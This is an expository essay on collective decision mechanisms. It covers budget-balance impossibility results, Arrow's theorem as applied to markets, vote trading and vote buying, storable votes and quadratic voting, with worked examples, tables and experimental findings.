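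Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that a strategy-proof rule that always picks the option with the highest total value must use payments of one form. Each person receives the sum of the others' values for the chosen option, plus an extra amount, usually negative, that depends only on what the others report. They also proved that no choice of extra amounts, and so no refund, makes the payments cancel out in every case.

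A case with two people shows why. B and C are deciding whether to hold a party, which each values at either 1 or −1. If both value it at 1, it goes ahead, each receives the other's 1, and the extra amounts must add up to −2 to balance the budget. If both value it at −1, there is no party and the extra amounts must add up to 0, as they must in each of the two cases where B and C disagree. The extra amounts therefore have to total −2 over the two cases of agreement and 0 over the two cases of disagreement. But each total is the sum of the same four numbers, one for each report that each person might make, so the budget can't balance in all four cases.

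The group could give the money to someone who has no say in the decision, if there is such a person. It could also accept a weaker guarantee of honesty. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found rules that balance the budget if honesty has to be each person's best choice only on average, given what people know about how others' values are spread. Quadratic voting likewise requires only approximate honesty and returns the payments.

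When people trade, the payments fall short instead. Suppose C owns a permit worth 20 to C and 35 to B. To keep both honest, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method charges B 20, the value C gives up, and pays C 35, the value B gains. Someone else must supply the missing 15.

Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem remains even if honesty has to be each person's best choice only on average. Two people bargain over one object, each knows only their own value for it, and neither can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. No rule can then make every worthwhile trade happen while letting both people take part willingly and using no outside money. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best rule makes the trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It completes 28% of possible trades, although 50% are worthwhile,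 but captures 84% of the possible gain because the worthwhile trades it misses are worth the least. The loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, which is the main reason large markets do better than bargaining between two people.

### Whose money counts

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method maximises the total that people are willing to pay, which is the same as welfare only if money matters equally to everyone. In the earlier vote, no won by 55 to 45. Suppose A's wealth doubles while everyone's feelings about the question stay the same. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, A will be willing to pay 90 instead of 45, and yes will win by 90 to 55.

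The organisers could correct for this by giving A a weight of one half, which Roberts's theorem allows. But a person who gains by looking poor has a reason to hide wealth, so the organisers would need a source of information other than A. A token system that records only accounts has no such source, and a rich holder could split a fortune among several accounts that all look poor.

Rankings don't show who is rich either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and Paul favours a transfer of money from Peter to him, while Peter opposes it. Both would hold the same preferences if their fortunes were reversed, so a rule based only on preferences has to treat the two cases alike. Arrow's conditions don't require this, because they allow a rule to also take into account who is poor. Adding up willingness to pay doesn't distinguish the cases either.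 If the transfer is 100, Paul would pay up to 100 for it and Peter up to 100 to stop it, so the sum is zero in both cases.

Some economists have argued that the total is a fair guide if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay compensation. In his 1950 article, Arrow credits this principle to Nicholas Kaldor. He also cites Tibor Scitovszky's finding that the principle can count a move from x to y as an improvement and then count the move back as one too. This can't happen under quasi-linear preferences, but it can when a change makes some people richer and so alters what they would pay, so using money doesn't always remove this kind of contradiction.

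### Does Arrow's theorem apply to markets at all?

Arrow thought his theorem applied to markets, and wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". He considered two selfish people who share ten units of each of two goods. The first person might get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. None of these divisions gives either person more of both goods than another does, so each person could rank the three in any order, and the theorem applies. With only one good, such as the water in the tank, the difficulty goes away because each person wants more of it and has only one possible selfish ranking.

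In an April 1954 article, Buchanan objected that Arrow had treated society as if it were a person with its own preferences. He traced both voting and the market to individualism, which he wrote "presumes no social utility", in a passage that Cafe Hayek quotes. People in a market choose for themselves rather than together, so he saw no reason to expect the overall result to be consistent in the way one person's choices are. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, he and Tullock added that such consistency wouldn't necessarily be desirable either.

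The economist Pierre Lemieux restated Buchanan's position on Econlib in 2023. If one person likes blue and another likes yellow, he asks, is society's favourite colour green, and must everyone drive a green car? In a market, each person buys a car in the colour they like.

Arrow replied in the second edition of his book, which Denis quotes at length. By collective rationality he had meant only that society's choices from different sets of options should fit together, not that society has a mind. He wanted this so that the result would not depend on the path by which people reach it. The vacant lot example has this problem, because the order of the votes decides the winner.

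Denis adds that people in a market collectively decide who ends up with what, without intending to. In Arrow's terms, "one blue car and one yellow car" is a social state, and people in the market have collectively chosen it over "two green cars".

Boettke and Leeson argue that Arrow's theorem is a problem for central planning but not for markets. A planner who wants to do the best for society needs a ranking of outcomes, and Arrow showed that people's preferences can't reliably supply one. Buyers and sellers can trade without such a ranking. Denis replies that this confuses the procedure with the ranking it produces, and that Arrow's conditions are as hard for a market to meet as for a plan.

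Denis then suggests a different way to exempt markets, which is that prices are amounts rather than rankings and can be compared across people. If one buyer offers £6 and another £5, the seller knows who offers more and by how much. The proof of Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so it would no longer apply. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method avoids the theorem in the same way and has the same drawback, since £6 from a rich buyer may stand for a weaker wish than £5 from a poor one. As Denis points out, this argument would also exempt voting methods that let people spread a limited budget of votes over several issues, so it doesn't separate markets from votes.

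Much of this argument comes from asking two different questions. Arrow's theorem is about rules that rank every pair of outcomes, whereas a market turns people's holdings into one allocation without ranking the others. Buchanan is therefore right that the theorem does not show any inconsistency in what people buy. But anyone who claims that the market's allocation is best for society needs a ranking, and Arrow's theorem is a serious obstacle to deriving one from individual rankings alone.

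Buchanan also defended cycles in voting. If majorities keep shifting, he argued, no group rules for good and today's losers can reverse a decision tomorrow. A, B and C could benefit from this while any two of them can outvote the third, but not once one of them holds 51 tokens. The argument also helps little with decisions that are hard to undo. Once the garage is built on the vacant lot, the voters who preferred the park can do little to reverse the decision, even though they hold 65 tokens.

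## What happens when votes can be bought and sold?

A has 45 tokens, six short of deciding every vote alone. If tokens are transferable, A could try to buy those six. Buying them might be good for the group, because majority rule ignores how much people care. Suppose that, in money, A would gain 90 from a proposal, while B would lose 30 and C would lose 20. The gain is larger than the combined losses, yet the proposal fails by 55 tokens to 45. If A bought six tokens from one of the others, the proposal would pass, and the seller could be better off too.

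Economists have hoped since the 1960s that trade would correct majority rule in this way. Casella and Macé surveyed the theory and laboratory experiments since then in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020). They concluded that trading votes with other people is usually inefficient, and that letting each person move their own votes from one decision to another works better.

### A good whose value depends on everyone else's

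A vote's influence depends on how everyone else's votes are divided, whereas a loaf of bread feeds its owner no matter how many loaves the neighbours have. This dependence is enough to prevent an ordinary market in votes from working.

In a competitive equilibrium, demand has to match supply at the going price. Suppose tokens cost 10 each. A wants exactly six, because 51 tokens decide everything and any more would be wasted. But once A has 51, the other 49 can't change anything, so B and C would sell those at any price above zero. They therefore offer all 55 of their tokens, while A wants only six. At a price of 20, A would rather sell than buy, so even more tokens are for sale. At a price of 0.50, B would get 17.50 for all 35 tokens and C 10 for all 20, which is less than either would lose if the proposal passed. Neither will sell the tokens that A needs, though A still wants them. No price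 in between works either, because as soon as it is high enough to tempt B or C, all 55 tokens come onto the market.

Private deals are just as unstable. If A pays C 21 to vote yes, A is left with 69 and C with 1, while B loses 30. B would do better to pay C 10 to vote no. A could then outbid B or make a deal with B instead, and the bargaining could go on indefinitely. No agreement can stop this, because some pair could always do better on its own. A and C can make 70 between them by passing the proposal, A and B can make 60, and B and C can guarantee themselves 0 by rejecting it. These amounts add up to 130, and each person belongs to two pairs, so satisfying all three pairs would take half of that, or 65. The proposal is worth only 40 to the group. Economists call this an empty *core*, meaning that whatever the group agrees, some of its members could make a better deal among themselves.

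### Votes for votes

People can also trade votes without money. Legislators often support each other's projects, a practice called logrolling. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock argued that logrolling lets people win the decisions they care about most by giving way on others. Riker and the political scientist Steven Brams answered in 1973 with an example that Casella and Macé reproduce. Three voters, A, B and C, have one vote each on six proposals. The table shows what each proposal is worth to each voter if it passes.

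| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trade, every proposal passes by two votes to one and everybody ends up with 2. But B loses 4 if proposal 2 passes, and C loses 4 if proposal 1 passes. If B gives C a vote on proposal 1 in return for C's vote on proposal 2, both proposals fail. B and C each avoid their loss of 4 but give up a gain of 2, and the swap leaves A 6 worse off. A then has reason to make a similar swap with B, and later with C.

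| After a swap between | Proposals that now fail | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 1, 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| A and C | All six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each swap, the two traders gain 2 each and the third person loses 6. After three swaps, everyone has made two profitable trades but is worse off than at the start. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook reported in 1980 that people also make such harmful trades in the laboratory.

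All three could agree to undo the swaps, but B and C would then have the same reason to start trading again. Casella and the economist Thomas Palfrey later proved that if groups of any size may trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a point where nobody wants to trade further. The result can still be unfair. If B and C follow their first swap with another on proposals 3 and 6, trading stops for good with B and C on 5 each and A on −8.

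Buchanan and Tullock had also hoped that trading votes would get rid of voting cycles and find what the majority really wants. R. E. Park showed in 1967 why it can't help with this when people judge each proposal separately. Suppose the group votes on each proposal without trading. Any other combination of decisions goes against the majority on at least one proposal, and that majority would vote to reverse it. So if one combination would beat every other in a majority vote, it must be the one reached without trading, and trade can only lead away from it.

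These examples assume that traders know what everyone wants. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, two committee members may swap votes on two issues without knowing each other's opinions. A swap may then change nothing, because the partner already agreed or the vote wasn't decisive. Jones found that trades usually lower the group's total welfare by overriding the majority, although they help when opinions are distributed in certain ways.

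Combining proposals in one bill has much the same effect as swapping votes, and whoever writes the bills can exploit it. Suppose voters A, B and C each have a project that brings them 3 and costs each of the others 2. Voted on separately, all three projects fail. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia showed how to pass them all by splitting them across three bills. The first bill contains half of A's project and half of B's, so A and B each gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and vote for it. The second combines half of A's project with half of C's, and the third combines half of B's with half of C's. Every bill passes by two to one, and every voter ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

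### An auction for control

Researchers needed a looser idea of equilibrium to study a market in which votes are bought and sold. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) uses what it calls an *ex ante* competitive equilibrium, in which people can choose at random between buying and selling. The price then has to balance supply and demand only on average. When the two don't match, chance determines whose orders go through, and each order is filled completely or not at all.

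In their example, three people have one vote each. Getting her way is worth 30 to Eve, 12 to Mary and 10 to Maud. Each is equally likely to want either result, and knows only her own wishes. The equilibrium price of a vote is 3. Eve tries to buy a vote, Maud offers hers, and Mary does either with equal probability, because both choices are worth 7.50 to her. If Mary tries to buy, she and Eve are equally likely to get Maud's vote. If Mary gets it, she ends up with 12 − 3 = 9. If Eve gets it, Eve controls the result and agrees with Mary half the time, which is worth 6 to Mary. If Mary offers her vote instead, Eve is equally likely to buy hers or Maud's, so Mary gets 6 + 3 = 9 if she sells and 6 if she doesn't.

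With more voters, the market looks even more like an auction for control. Everybody except the two people with the most at stake offers to sell. Those two each try to buy enough votes for a majority, because anything less is useless if the other gets one. In a committee of five, each buyer wants two more votes, but only three are for sale. One gets two and then holds three of the five votes. The other gets none, and the third seller keeps a vote that no longer matters. Whenever votes change hands in this equilibrium, one person ends up deciding alone.

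The buyer with the most at stake usually wins. The others' wishes then don't affect the decision, so the group can be worse off overall than under majority rule. In a three-person example, majority rule gives each woman her way three times in four, for a total value of 39. The market gives Eve control three times in four and Mary once in four, for a total value of 38.75. The market would do better only if Eve's stake exceeded 32. If her stake were 15, the market would be worth about 25.6 and majority rule about 27.8.

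Casella and colleagues proved that majority rule always does better than a vote market if the electorate is large enough. With 501 voters, a vote gives its owner a 51.8% chance of getting the preferred result under majority rule. In the market, the average chance is 50.1%, because only one person has any control. The market would do better only if the highest stake were about 20 times the average. If stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, majority rule does better for every electorate size.

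### The market in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested this with Caltech students in June 2009, in four sessions of five people and four of nine. In each round, everyone had one vote, and the computer assigned each student a preferred result and the number of points it was worth. The students then had two minutes to post offers and trade votes before the majority decided. A loan of 10,000 points ensured that hardly anyone ran short of money. Each session had 20 rounds, with a new set of stakes after every five.

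The sets of stakes differed in how far the top two stood above the rest. For five people, one set was 753, 501, 282, 125 and 31 points, and another was 753, 501, 404, 298 and 177. In theory, the price depends on the second-highest stake, so it should be the same for both sets, at 84 points if people don't mind risk and up to 168 if they do. Prices began high and fell with experience, and were estimated to be heading toward 117 and 162. With nine people and the same two top stakes, the estimates were 136 and 143, above the predicted range of 50 to 100.

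One of the two people with the highest stakes gained a majority in 62.5% of rounds with five people, and in 80% of rounds in the final set. With nine people, this happened in 10% and 20% of rounds. In a group of nine, a person needs four extra votes for a majority, and students nearly always traded votes one at a time, so two minutes may have been too short to buy enough. When the other stakes were low, as in the first set above, one of the top two took control in all 20 rounds.

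The market did significantly better than majority rule would have done in only one of the eight combinations of group size and stakes. It did significantly worse in all four where the other people's stakes were fairly high, and in the remaining three the difference was not significant. Inequality of wealth can't easily explain the losses, because everybody had the same loan.

### Minorities and party leaders

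In that experiment, nobody knew which side had more supporters. People usually do know, and the best argument for letting people sell votes is that it could help a minority that cares deeply. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) studies the case where people know which side is the majority. In its equilibrium, only the person who cares most on each side tries to buy votes, and everyone else offers to sell. The majority's buyer has to buy votes from allies who would otherwise sell to the other side. The minority's buyer is often more aggressive, because the minority is certain to lose without a trade.

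The minority then wins too often. With stakes spread evenly, a minority of one wins at least a third of the time among nine voters and almost 29% of the time among 21. But the minority has the greater total stake no more often than its fraction of the voters, which is 11% with nine voters and under 5% with 21. As the electorate grows, both buyers almost always try for a majority, only one can succeed, and chance decides which. The minority's chance of winning therefore approaches one half, whether it makes up 5% of voters or 45%. In large electorates, vote trading always lowers welfare.

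*Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) compares the open market with bargaining between two leaders, each representing a whole party. The majority leader owns the decision, as C owned the permit in the earlier example, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies and some worthwhile deals fail. In the paper's bidding game, the minority leader offers half of what winning is worth to the minority, so a deal goes through only if the minority values the decision at least twice as much as the majority does. The predictions for a majority of three and a minority of two were as follows.

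| Trade between | Minority wins | Minority should win | Share of the highest possible payoff | Same, without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | 25% | 50% | 94% | 75% |
| Individuals in an open market | 52.5% | 22.5% | 84% | 95% |

Students at New York University and Caltech then played four sessions with leaders and six with an open market, each lasting 25 rounds. Payoffs were higher than they would have been without trade in every session with leaders, and lower in every session with an open market. As predicted, the minority won too rarely with leaders and too often in the market.

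The table makes leaders look better than they would be in practice. The computer gave each leader one random stake between 1 and 100, so the minority leader had the larger stake half the time. If each leader's stake had been the sum of the party members' stakes, as in the market, a deal between leaders would have raised the expected payoff only from 95% to 96.5% of the maximum. The model also assumes that leaders care about all their members equally and compensate them for lost votes.

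### Buying from people who don't expect to matter

People outside the group can also buy votes, and they can pay very little. Suppose a property developer with no tokens wants the proposal to pass, and offers B and C 1 each to vote yes. If B expects C to accept, B expects the proposal to pass anyway and might as well take the money. C can reason in the same way. If both accept, they lose 50 between them in exchange for 2.

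B and C could protect themselves by both refusing, because each would then have the deciding vote and wouldn't give it up for 1. But the developer can offer a better contract, like those the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described in 2007. B gets 31 if B's vote turns out to be decisive and 1 if it doesn't, and C gets 21 or 1 on the same terms. Accepting now leaves each better off by 1, whatever the other does. Both accept, so the proposal gets all 100 tokens, neither vote is decisive, and the developer pays a total of 2.

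Competition between buyers doesn't necessarily raise the price of votes. In a 2004 draft of *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky analysed an election in which two parties bid for votes. If voters care only about the result and not about how they vote, the party with the larger budget wins at negligible cost, because a poorer party gains nothing by bidding if its rival can always outbid it. In the published version (2008), the parties can offer both immediate payments and promises that depend on the result.

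Their condition matters because many people would be ashamed to vote against their convictions and would want payment for doing so. In the draft, the outcome also changes if the law bans immediate payments and allows only promises that fall due after the election. The winner then depends on the leading party's initial support as well as on the two budgets. A voter holding a promise still stands to gain from the result, unlike one who has already been paid.

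### Promises that depend on the result

Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, studied committees whose members promise each other money, to be paid only if a proposal passes or only if it fails, and then vote as they like. They proved that if a proposal is worth more in total than it costs, there are always stable sets of promises under which it passes.

In the example, A would promise 50, perhaps 30 to B and 20 to C. A needs only one of them to vote yes, but a promise of 21 to C alone would not be safe, because B could offer C more to vote no. If A promises 50, B and C can't gain by acting together against the proposal, and A still keeps 40. The 50 could be divided differently, so the theory predicts the total payment but not who gets what.

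The earlier proof that no deal is safe depends on people being free to abandon one deal for another. A and C would still like to stop paying B and share the 30, but Lazrak and Zhang assume that nobody can withdraw or reduce a promise unless its recipient agrees. They show that stability can fail without this rule. They also assume that everyone knows what the proposal is worth to everyone else and that people always keep their promises. These assumptions may suit a board or a small legislature, but they are much less realistic for a large electorate.

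Another remedy is to remove the threshold. If the result can be divided, as in the token lottery or the water market, every vote changes it a little, and no vote becomes worthless when someone reaches 51%. Casella and Macé report that Xefteris and Ziros found an equilibrium with trade under these conditions. Trade leaves nobody worse off on average if voters don't know each other's preferences and those preferences all come from the same distribution. In a later laboratory test, such trade did raise welfare, though some participants lost in the long run. If preferences are public, only the person who cares most on each side buys, and the group can again do worse than without trade. The threshold therefore explains much, but not all, of the trouble with vote markets.

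### Trading with oneself

Storable votes let people move their votes from one decision to another, but not sell them. Casella proposed the idea in 2005, and Rafael Hortala-Vallve independently developed a similar one. Each voter gets as many votes as there are decisions and may put several on the same one.

Suppose A, B and C each have two votes to use on two yes-or-no questions, and A disagrees with the other two on both. Winning the first question is worth 10 to A and 2 to each of the others, and winning the second is worth 1 to A and 8 to each of the others. Under ordinary majority rule, B and C win both, for a total of 20. With storable votes, A puts both votes on the first question while B and C put theirs on the second. A wins the first, B and C win the second, and the total is 26. Logrolling couldn't have helped A, because B and C already win both questions without A's vote.

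Storable votes don't always produce the best result, because people consider where a vote might be decisive as well as where they care most. If B and C guess that A will put everything on the first question, they may put some votes there to block it. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a group can get as close as it likes to the best result by linking enough decisions. But their rule requires everyone's stated preferences to fit a pattern that the organiser knows in advance, so it is more a proof of what is possible than a practical design.

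In a large electorate, most people would put all their votes on the one question they care about most. Casella and Andrew Gelman therefore suggested a simpler version, in which each person has one ordinary vote on every question plus a single bonus vote. They proved that the bonus vote, whatever its weight, raises expected welfare above that of majority rule if neither side of any question has a built-in advantage in numbers or strength of feeling. If one side does, whether the bonus vote helps depends on the facts of the case. Casella and Luis Sanchez had about 600 Californians vote on four propositions planned for the 2016 ballot, then used the responses to simulate thousands of elections. Storable votes consistently did better than majority rule, as did a version of quadratic voting. But there was often little room for improvement, because majority rule alone already secured between 72%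 and 95% of the possible gain over random decisions.

### Should votes be for sale?

Many people would oppose selling votes even if it worked well. In 1970, the American economist James Tobin argued that a political process is legitimate only if vote sales are illegal, and that a market in votes would concentrate power among the rich. He held this view even though he accepted the standard argument that a voluntary sale benefits both buyer and seller. He thought votes are among the few things a society should divide equally, and that equal division achieves little if people can sell what they receive.

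The political philosopher Michael Walzer put the objection more broadly in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that societies distribute different goods for different reasons, such as medical care by need and public office by merit. Unequal wealth is tolerable as long as it buys only what is properly for sale, but it becomes domination when it also buys justice, office or votes. Casella and Macé set ethics aside for most of their survey, but end by calling people's repugnance at linking wealth and political power "justified".

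The philosopher Christopher Freiman defended legal vote markets in 2014. He argued that they benefit buyers and sellers, and that citizens are already free to vote selfishly, carelessly or not at all. Selling a vote also resembles voting for a candidate who promises you a tax cut, which is legal. Defenders can answer Tobin that the rich already buy influence through donations and lobbying, and that a ban only stops poor people from getting a share of the money.

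That share would probably be tiny, because a buyer can pay very little to people who don't expect their votes to affect the result. The comparison with tax cuts is also weaker than it looks, because a candidate's promise takes effect only if the candidate wins, and it usually benefits people who voted the other way too. Voters can therefore still weigh it against everything else the candidate would do. A payment in advance gives the seller no reason to care about the result.

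The better argument for allowing people to sell their votes is freedom. Someone whose vote will almost certainly not be decisive loses nothing by selling it, so forbidding the sale seems high-handed. But B and C lost 50 between them, although each accepted an offer worth taking. Like Buchanan's trader who votes to ban billboards, B may want a ban on selling votes because it would also bind C. Defenders of vote selling can reply that ignorant voters also harm others and nobody fines them. That is true, but ignorant voters don't all err in the direction one buyer has chosen.

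The moral argument is strongest for states, where an equal vote expresses citizens' equal standing and few people can easily leave. It is weaker for companies and DAOs, where members joined knowing that anyone could buy votes. The welfare argument applies whether or not the voters are citizens. Even when everyone has the same amount of money, a vote market can give control to one person who gains less than the others lose.

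## Can a price rule make vote buying work?

In a market where every vote costs the same, anyone who wants control keeps buying until they have a majority. Some economists have proposed changing the price of votes rather than banning their sale. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes from the organisers instead of from each other, and *v* votes cost *v* squared units of money or credit. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each further vote costs more than the last. The side with more votes wins, and in the money version the organisers return the payments to the group.

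### Why the square?

Under the earlier proposal, which fails when each token counts as one vote, A would gain 90, B would lose 30 and C would lose 20. Suppose each of them believes that every vote they buy raises their chance of getting their way by 10 percentage points. A vote is then worth 9 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C. Someone who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* for one more, so A stops buying when 2*v* = 9, at 4.5 votes. B stops at 1.5 and C at 1, so the proposal passes by 4.5 votes to 2.5.

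If each vote raises the chance of winning by *p* and winning is worth *u*, a voter buys votes until the cost of one more, 2*v*, equals its expected benefit, *pu*. The voter therefore buys *v* = *pu*/2 votes. Everyone buys votes in the same proportion to their value, so the side with the larger total value also has more votes.

A pays 20.25, B pays 2.25 and C pays 1. Each person then receives the average of what the other two paid, which is about 1.6 for A, 10.6 for B and 11.3 for C. Unlike Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, these can go back to the group without giving anyone a reason to vote differently, because nobody's votes change what the others pay.

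With a constant price, by contrast, each voter wants either as many votes as possible or none, so the number they want doesn't show how much they care. At 5 per vote, A wants as many as possible because each one is worth 9 to A, the tenth as much as the first, while B and C want none. At 2.50, A and B both want as many as possible.

Other powers of *v* make people stop buying, but at the wrong number of votes. The proposal should pass in the table's first case, where A gains 90 and the others lose 50 in total, and fail in the second, where B loses 50 and C loses 45.

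| Cost of *v* votes | Votes grow with | Losses of 30 and 20: for and against | Losses of 50 and 45: for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | The square of the value | 36 to 5.8, passes | 36 to 20.1, passes |
| *v* squared | The value | 4.5 to 2.5, passes | 4.5 to 4.75, fails |
| *v* cubed | The square root of the value | 1.73 to 1.82, fails | 1.73 to 2.52, fails |

When the cost of buying votes is the number bought raised to some power, only the square leads people to buy votes in proportion to how strongly they feel. Lower powers give too much weight to strong feelings, and as the power falls towards 1, the person who cares most decides alone. Higher powers give them too little weight, and as the power grows, everybody ends up casting one vote, as under majority rule.

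The quadratic price can also be explained by the harm a voter does to others. A's votes change the result only when the others' net vote against A is smaller than A's own total. Doubling A's votes makes this about twice as likely and, on average, doubles the others' loss when it happens, so the expected harm rises fourfold. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang found that charging people for the harm they can expect to cause, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed, leads to a quadratic price in very large groups (reported in Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, 2023).

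### The theorem and its condition

Groves and Ledyard suggested quadratic charges in 1977 for deciding how much of a public good to supply, and Hylland and Zeckhauser made an early version of the argument above in 1980. In *Quadratic Voting* (2018), Lalley and Weyl turned that argument into a theorem about yes-or-no decisions. They considered any smooth price rule under which each additional vote costs at least as much as the last and votes for either side cost the same. They called a rule robustly optimal if the side with the larger total value wins for every number of voters, every set of values and every *p*. Only quadratic rules, which charge a constant times *v* squared for *v* votes, are robustly optimal.

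*An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017) proves this by giving a counterexample for every price rule other than the quadratic one. With a cubic price, for instance, someone who cares four times as much casts only twice as many votes. If ten people value yes at 10 each and three value no at 40 each, no is worth 120 in total and yes is worth 100, but yes wins by a ratio of 10 to 6. If a rule makes votes grow faster than values, a few intense voters can instead beat a larger number who care more in total.

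The theorem assumes that all voters agree on *p*, the chance that an extra vote changes the result. Economists call this price-taking, because buyers in a large market likewise treat the price as given. The assumption is poor for three voters, since A can see that 4.5 votes will probably decide the result.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) works out what fully rational voters would do when they know only their own value and the distribution from which everyone's values come. In a large group, almost all of them face nearly the same *p*.

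The exceptions are people with extreme views. Suppose most people lean towards yes, and the strongest possible opponent would pay 100 for a no, which buys 10 votes. If yes were ahead by only 5, many opponents would find it worth overturning the result alone. If yes were ahead by 20, nobody would try, so its supporters would have no reason to buy votes. When the result switches sharply from no to yes, the lead therefore settles at about 10 votes, whether there are a thousand voters or a million. An opponent willing to pay very close to 100 still buys enough votes to win, but the chance that such a person exists is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

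The expected loss of welfare shrinks at the same rate, which Lalley and Weyl compare to the rate at which markets for ordinary goods become efficient as competition grows. They also cite simulations of smaller groups in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the possible welfare, while one person, one vote could lose nearly all of it. In laboratory experiments, people's votes were roughly proportional to how much they valued the outcome, with some noise.

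### Three rules with one name

People use the term quadratic voting for at least three rules, and the theorem does not cover them equally.

| Version | What voters give up | Who can cast the most votes | What the number of votes reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying money | Money | Whoever will pay the most | Willingness to pay |
| Spending equal credits | Influence on other questions | Nobody; all have the same budget | Which questions matter most to each voter |
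| Square-root weighting | Nothing | The largest holder | The size of the balance |

In Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper, voters spend "voice credits" that the community has distributed fairly. The paper assumes so many future decisions that a saved credit is always worth the same to its owner, which makes the credits behave much like money. With a fixed budget and a short list of questions, credits have no use beyond those questions, so the same calculation no longer applies.

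Casella and Sanchez show in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that if a vote has the same chance of mattering on every question, a voter then does best by casting votes in proportion to the value of each question. Of the two questions that illustrated storable votes, the first is worth 10 to A and 2 each to B and C, and the second is worth 1 to A and 8 each to B and C. With 100 credits each to use across both questions, A casts 9.95 votes on the first and 1 on the second, while B and C each cast 2.4 and 9.7. A wins the first question and B and C win the second, for a total value of 26, the same as with storable votes.

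The two systems differ more when a voter cares almost equally about two questions. If votes were equally likely to matter on both, someone who values them at 6 and 5 would put every storable vote on the first. With 100 credits and quadratic prices, the same person casts 7.7 votes on the first and 6.4 on the second. Lalley and Weyl criticise storable votes for letting the most intense voters decide, as a constant price does. Their criticism goes too far, because everyone gets the same number of storable votes.

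Equal credits can't show that one person cares more than another about everything. If both questions mattered a hundred times as much to B, B would cast the same votes. With only one question, everybody would spend all 100 credits to cast 10 votes, which is equivalent to one person, one vote.

Under square-root weighting, A has 6.7 votes however much A cares about the outcome. No price gives A a reason to cast fewer, so the theorem does not apply. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, describe quadratic voting in token systems as taking the square root of a person's holdings, yet credit it with the efficiency of the priced version.

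Some voting rules proposed for blockchains fall between the second and third versions. In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025), voters spread their votes across several proposals, and the squares of those votes must add up to their stake. A could cast 6.7 votes on one proposal or 4.7 on each of two. A has to choose between proposals, but starts with more credits than B or C. The paper also recommends keeping votes secret until everyone has voted, because someone who votes last and sees the totals can work out where their votes will have the most effect.

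### More than two options

With three or more options, quadratic voting shares a problem with ordinary elections. People who think only two options can win spend everything on those two, even if most would prefer a third. Eguia and colleagues address this by letting people buy votes against options as well as for them, at the same quadratic price. The result is partly random, and each extra vote of lead multiplies an option's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With two options, a three-vote lead wins 95% of the time.

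They proved that as the group grows, the probability that the option with the highest total value wins approaches one, and each person's payment approaches zero. The result requires votes against an option, because these let people push down a front-runner they dislike without first agreeing on a replacement.

In one of Eguia and colleagues' examples, 300 people choose among three options. About half value them at 3, 2 and 0, and the rest at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option is the best compromise but nobody's favourite, like the playground that the token lottery never picks. It gets no votes if everyone votes for their favourite, but under their rule it wins more than 96% of the time. It still wins 57% of the time if everyone wrongly believes that almost the whole group is of the first type.

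The theorem assumes that people's values are independent of each other and that nobody colludes. Its result can also fail if people's beliefs about their chance of swinging the vote are correlated with their preferences. For example, if supporters of a poor option overestimate that chance, they will buy too many votes and may win.

### Fixed budgets and honest reports

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, studied a rule that gives each person the same fixed number of credits to buy whole votes for or against several options. The votes on each option cost the square of their number, so four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. The researchers proved that an option most people rank first can lose, which protects minorities with strong preferences. They also proved that adding a near-copy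 of a losing option doesn't change the winner if votes for the other options stay the same. Voters may still gain by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite.

A fixed budget can reveal how much people care only if they have several questions or options to spend it on. When leftover credits are worth nothing, as in Georgescu and colleagues' model, everyone would spend the whole budget on a choice between two options, and the result would again be one person, one vote. They also argue that, in large groups, the efficiency of the money version carries over to fixed budgets because individual payments become tiny. This doesn't follow, since the payments are tiny because people would rather keep their money, and they have no such reason to keep credits.

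Equal credits alone do not guarantee honesty either. A voter who thinks one question is already settled will move credits to a closer one. Organisers could prevent this by making every vote change the chance of yes by the same amount. With 100 credits each, A, B and C can together cast at most 30 votes on a question. If the chance of yes is one half plus the lead of yes divided by 60, each vote always shifts that chance by one sixtieth, and each voter does best by voting in proportion to their values, whatever the others do.

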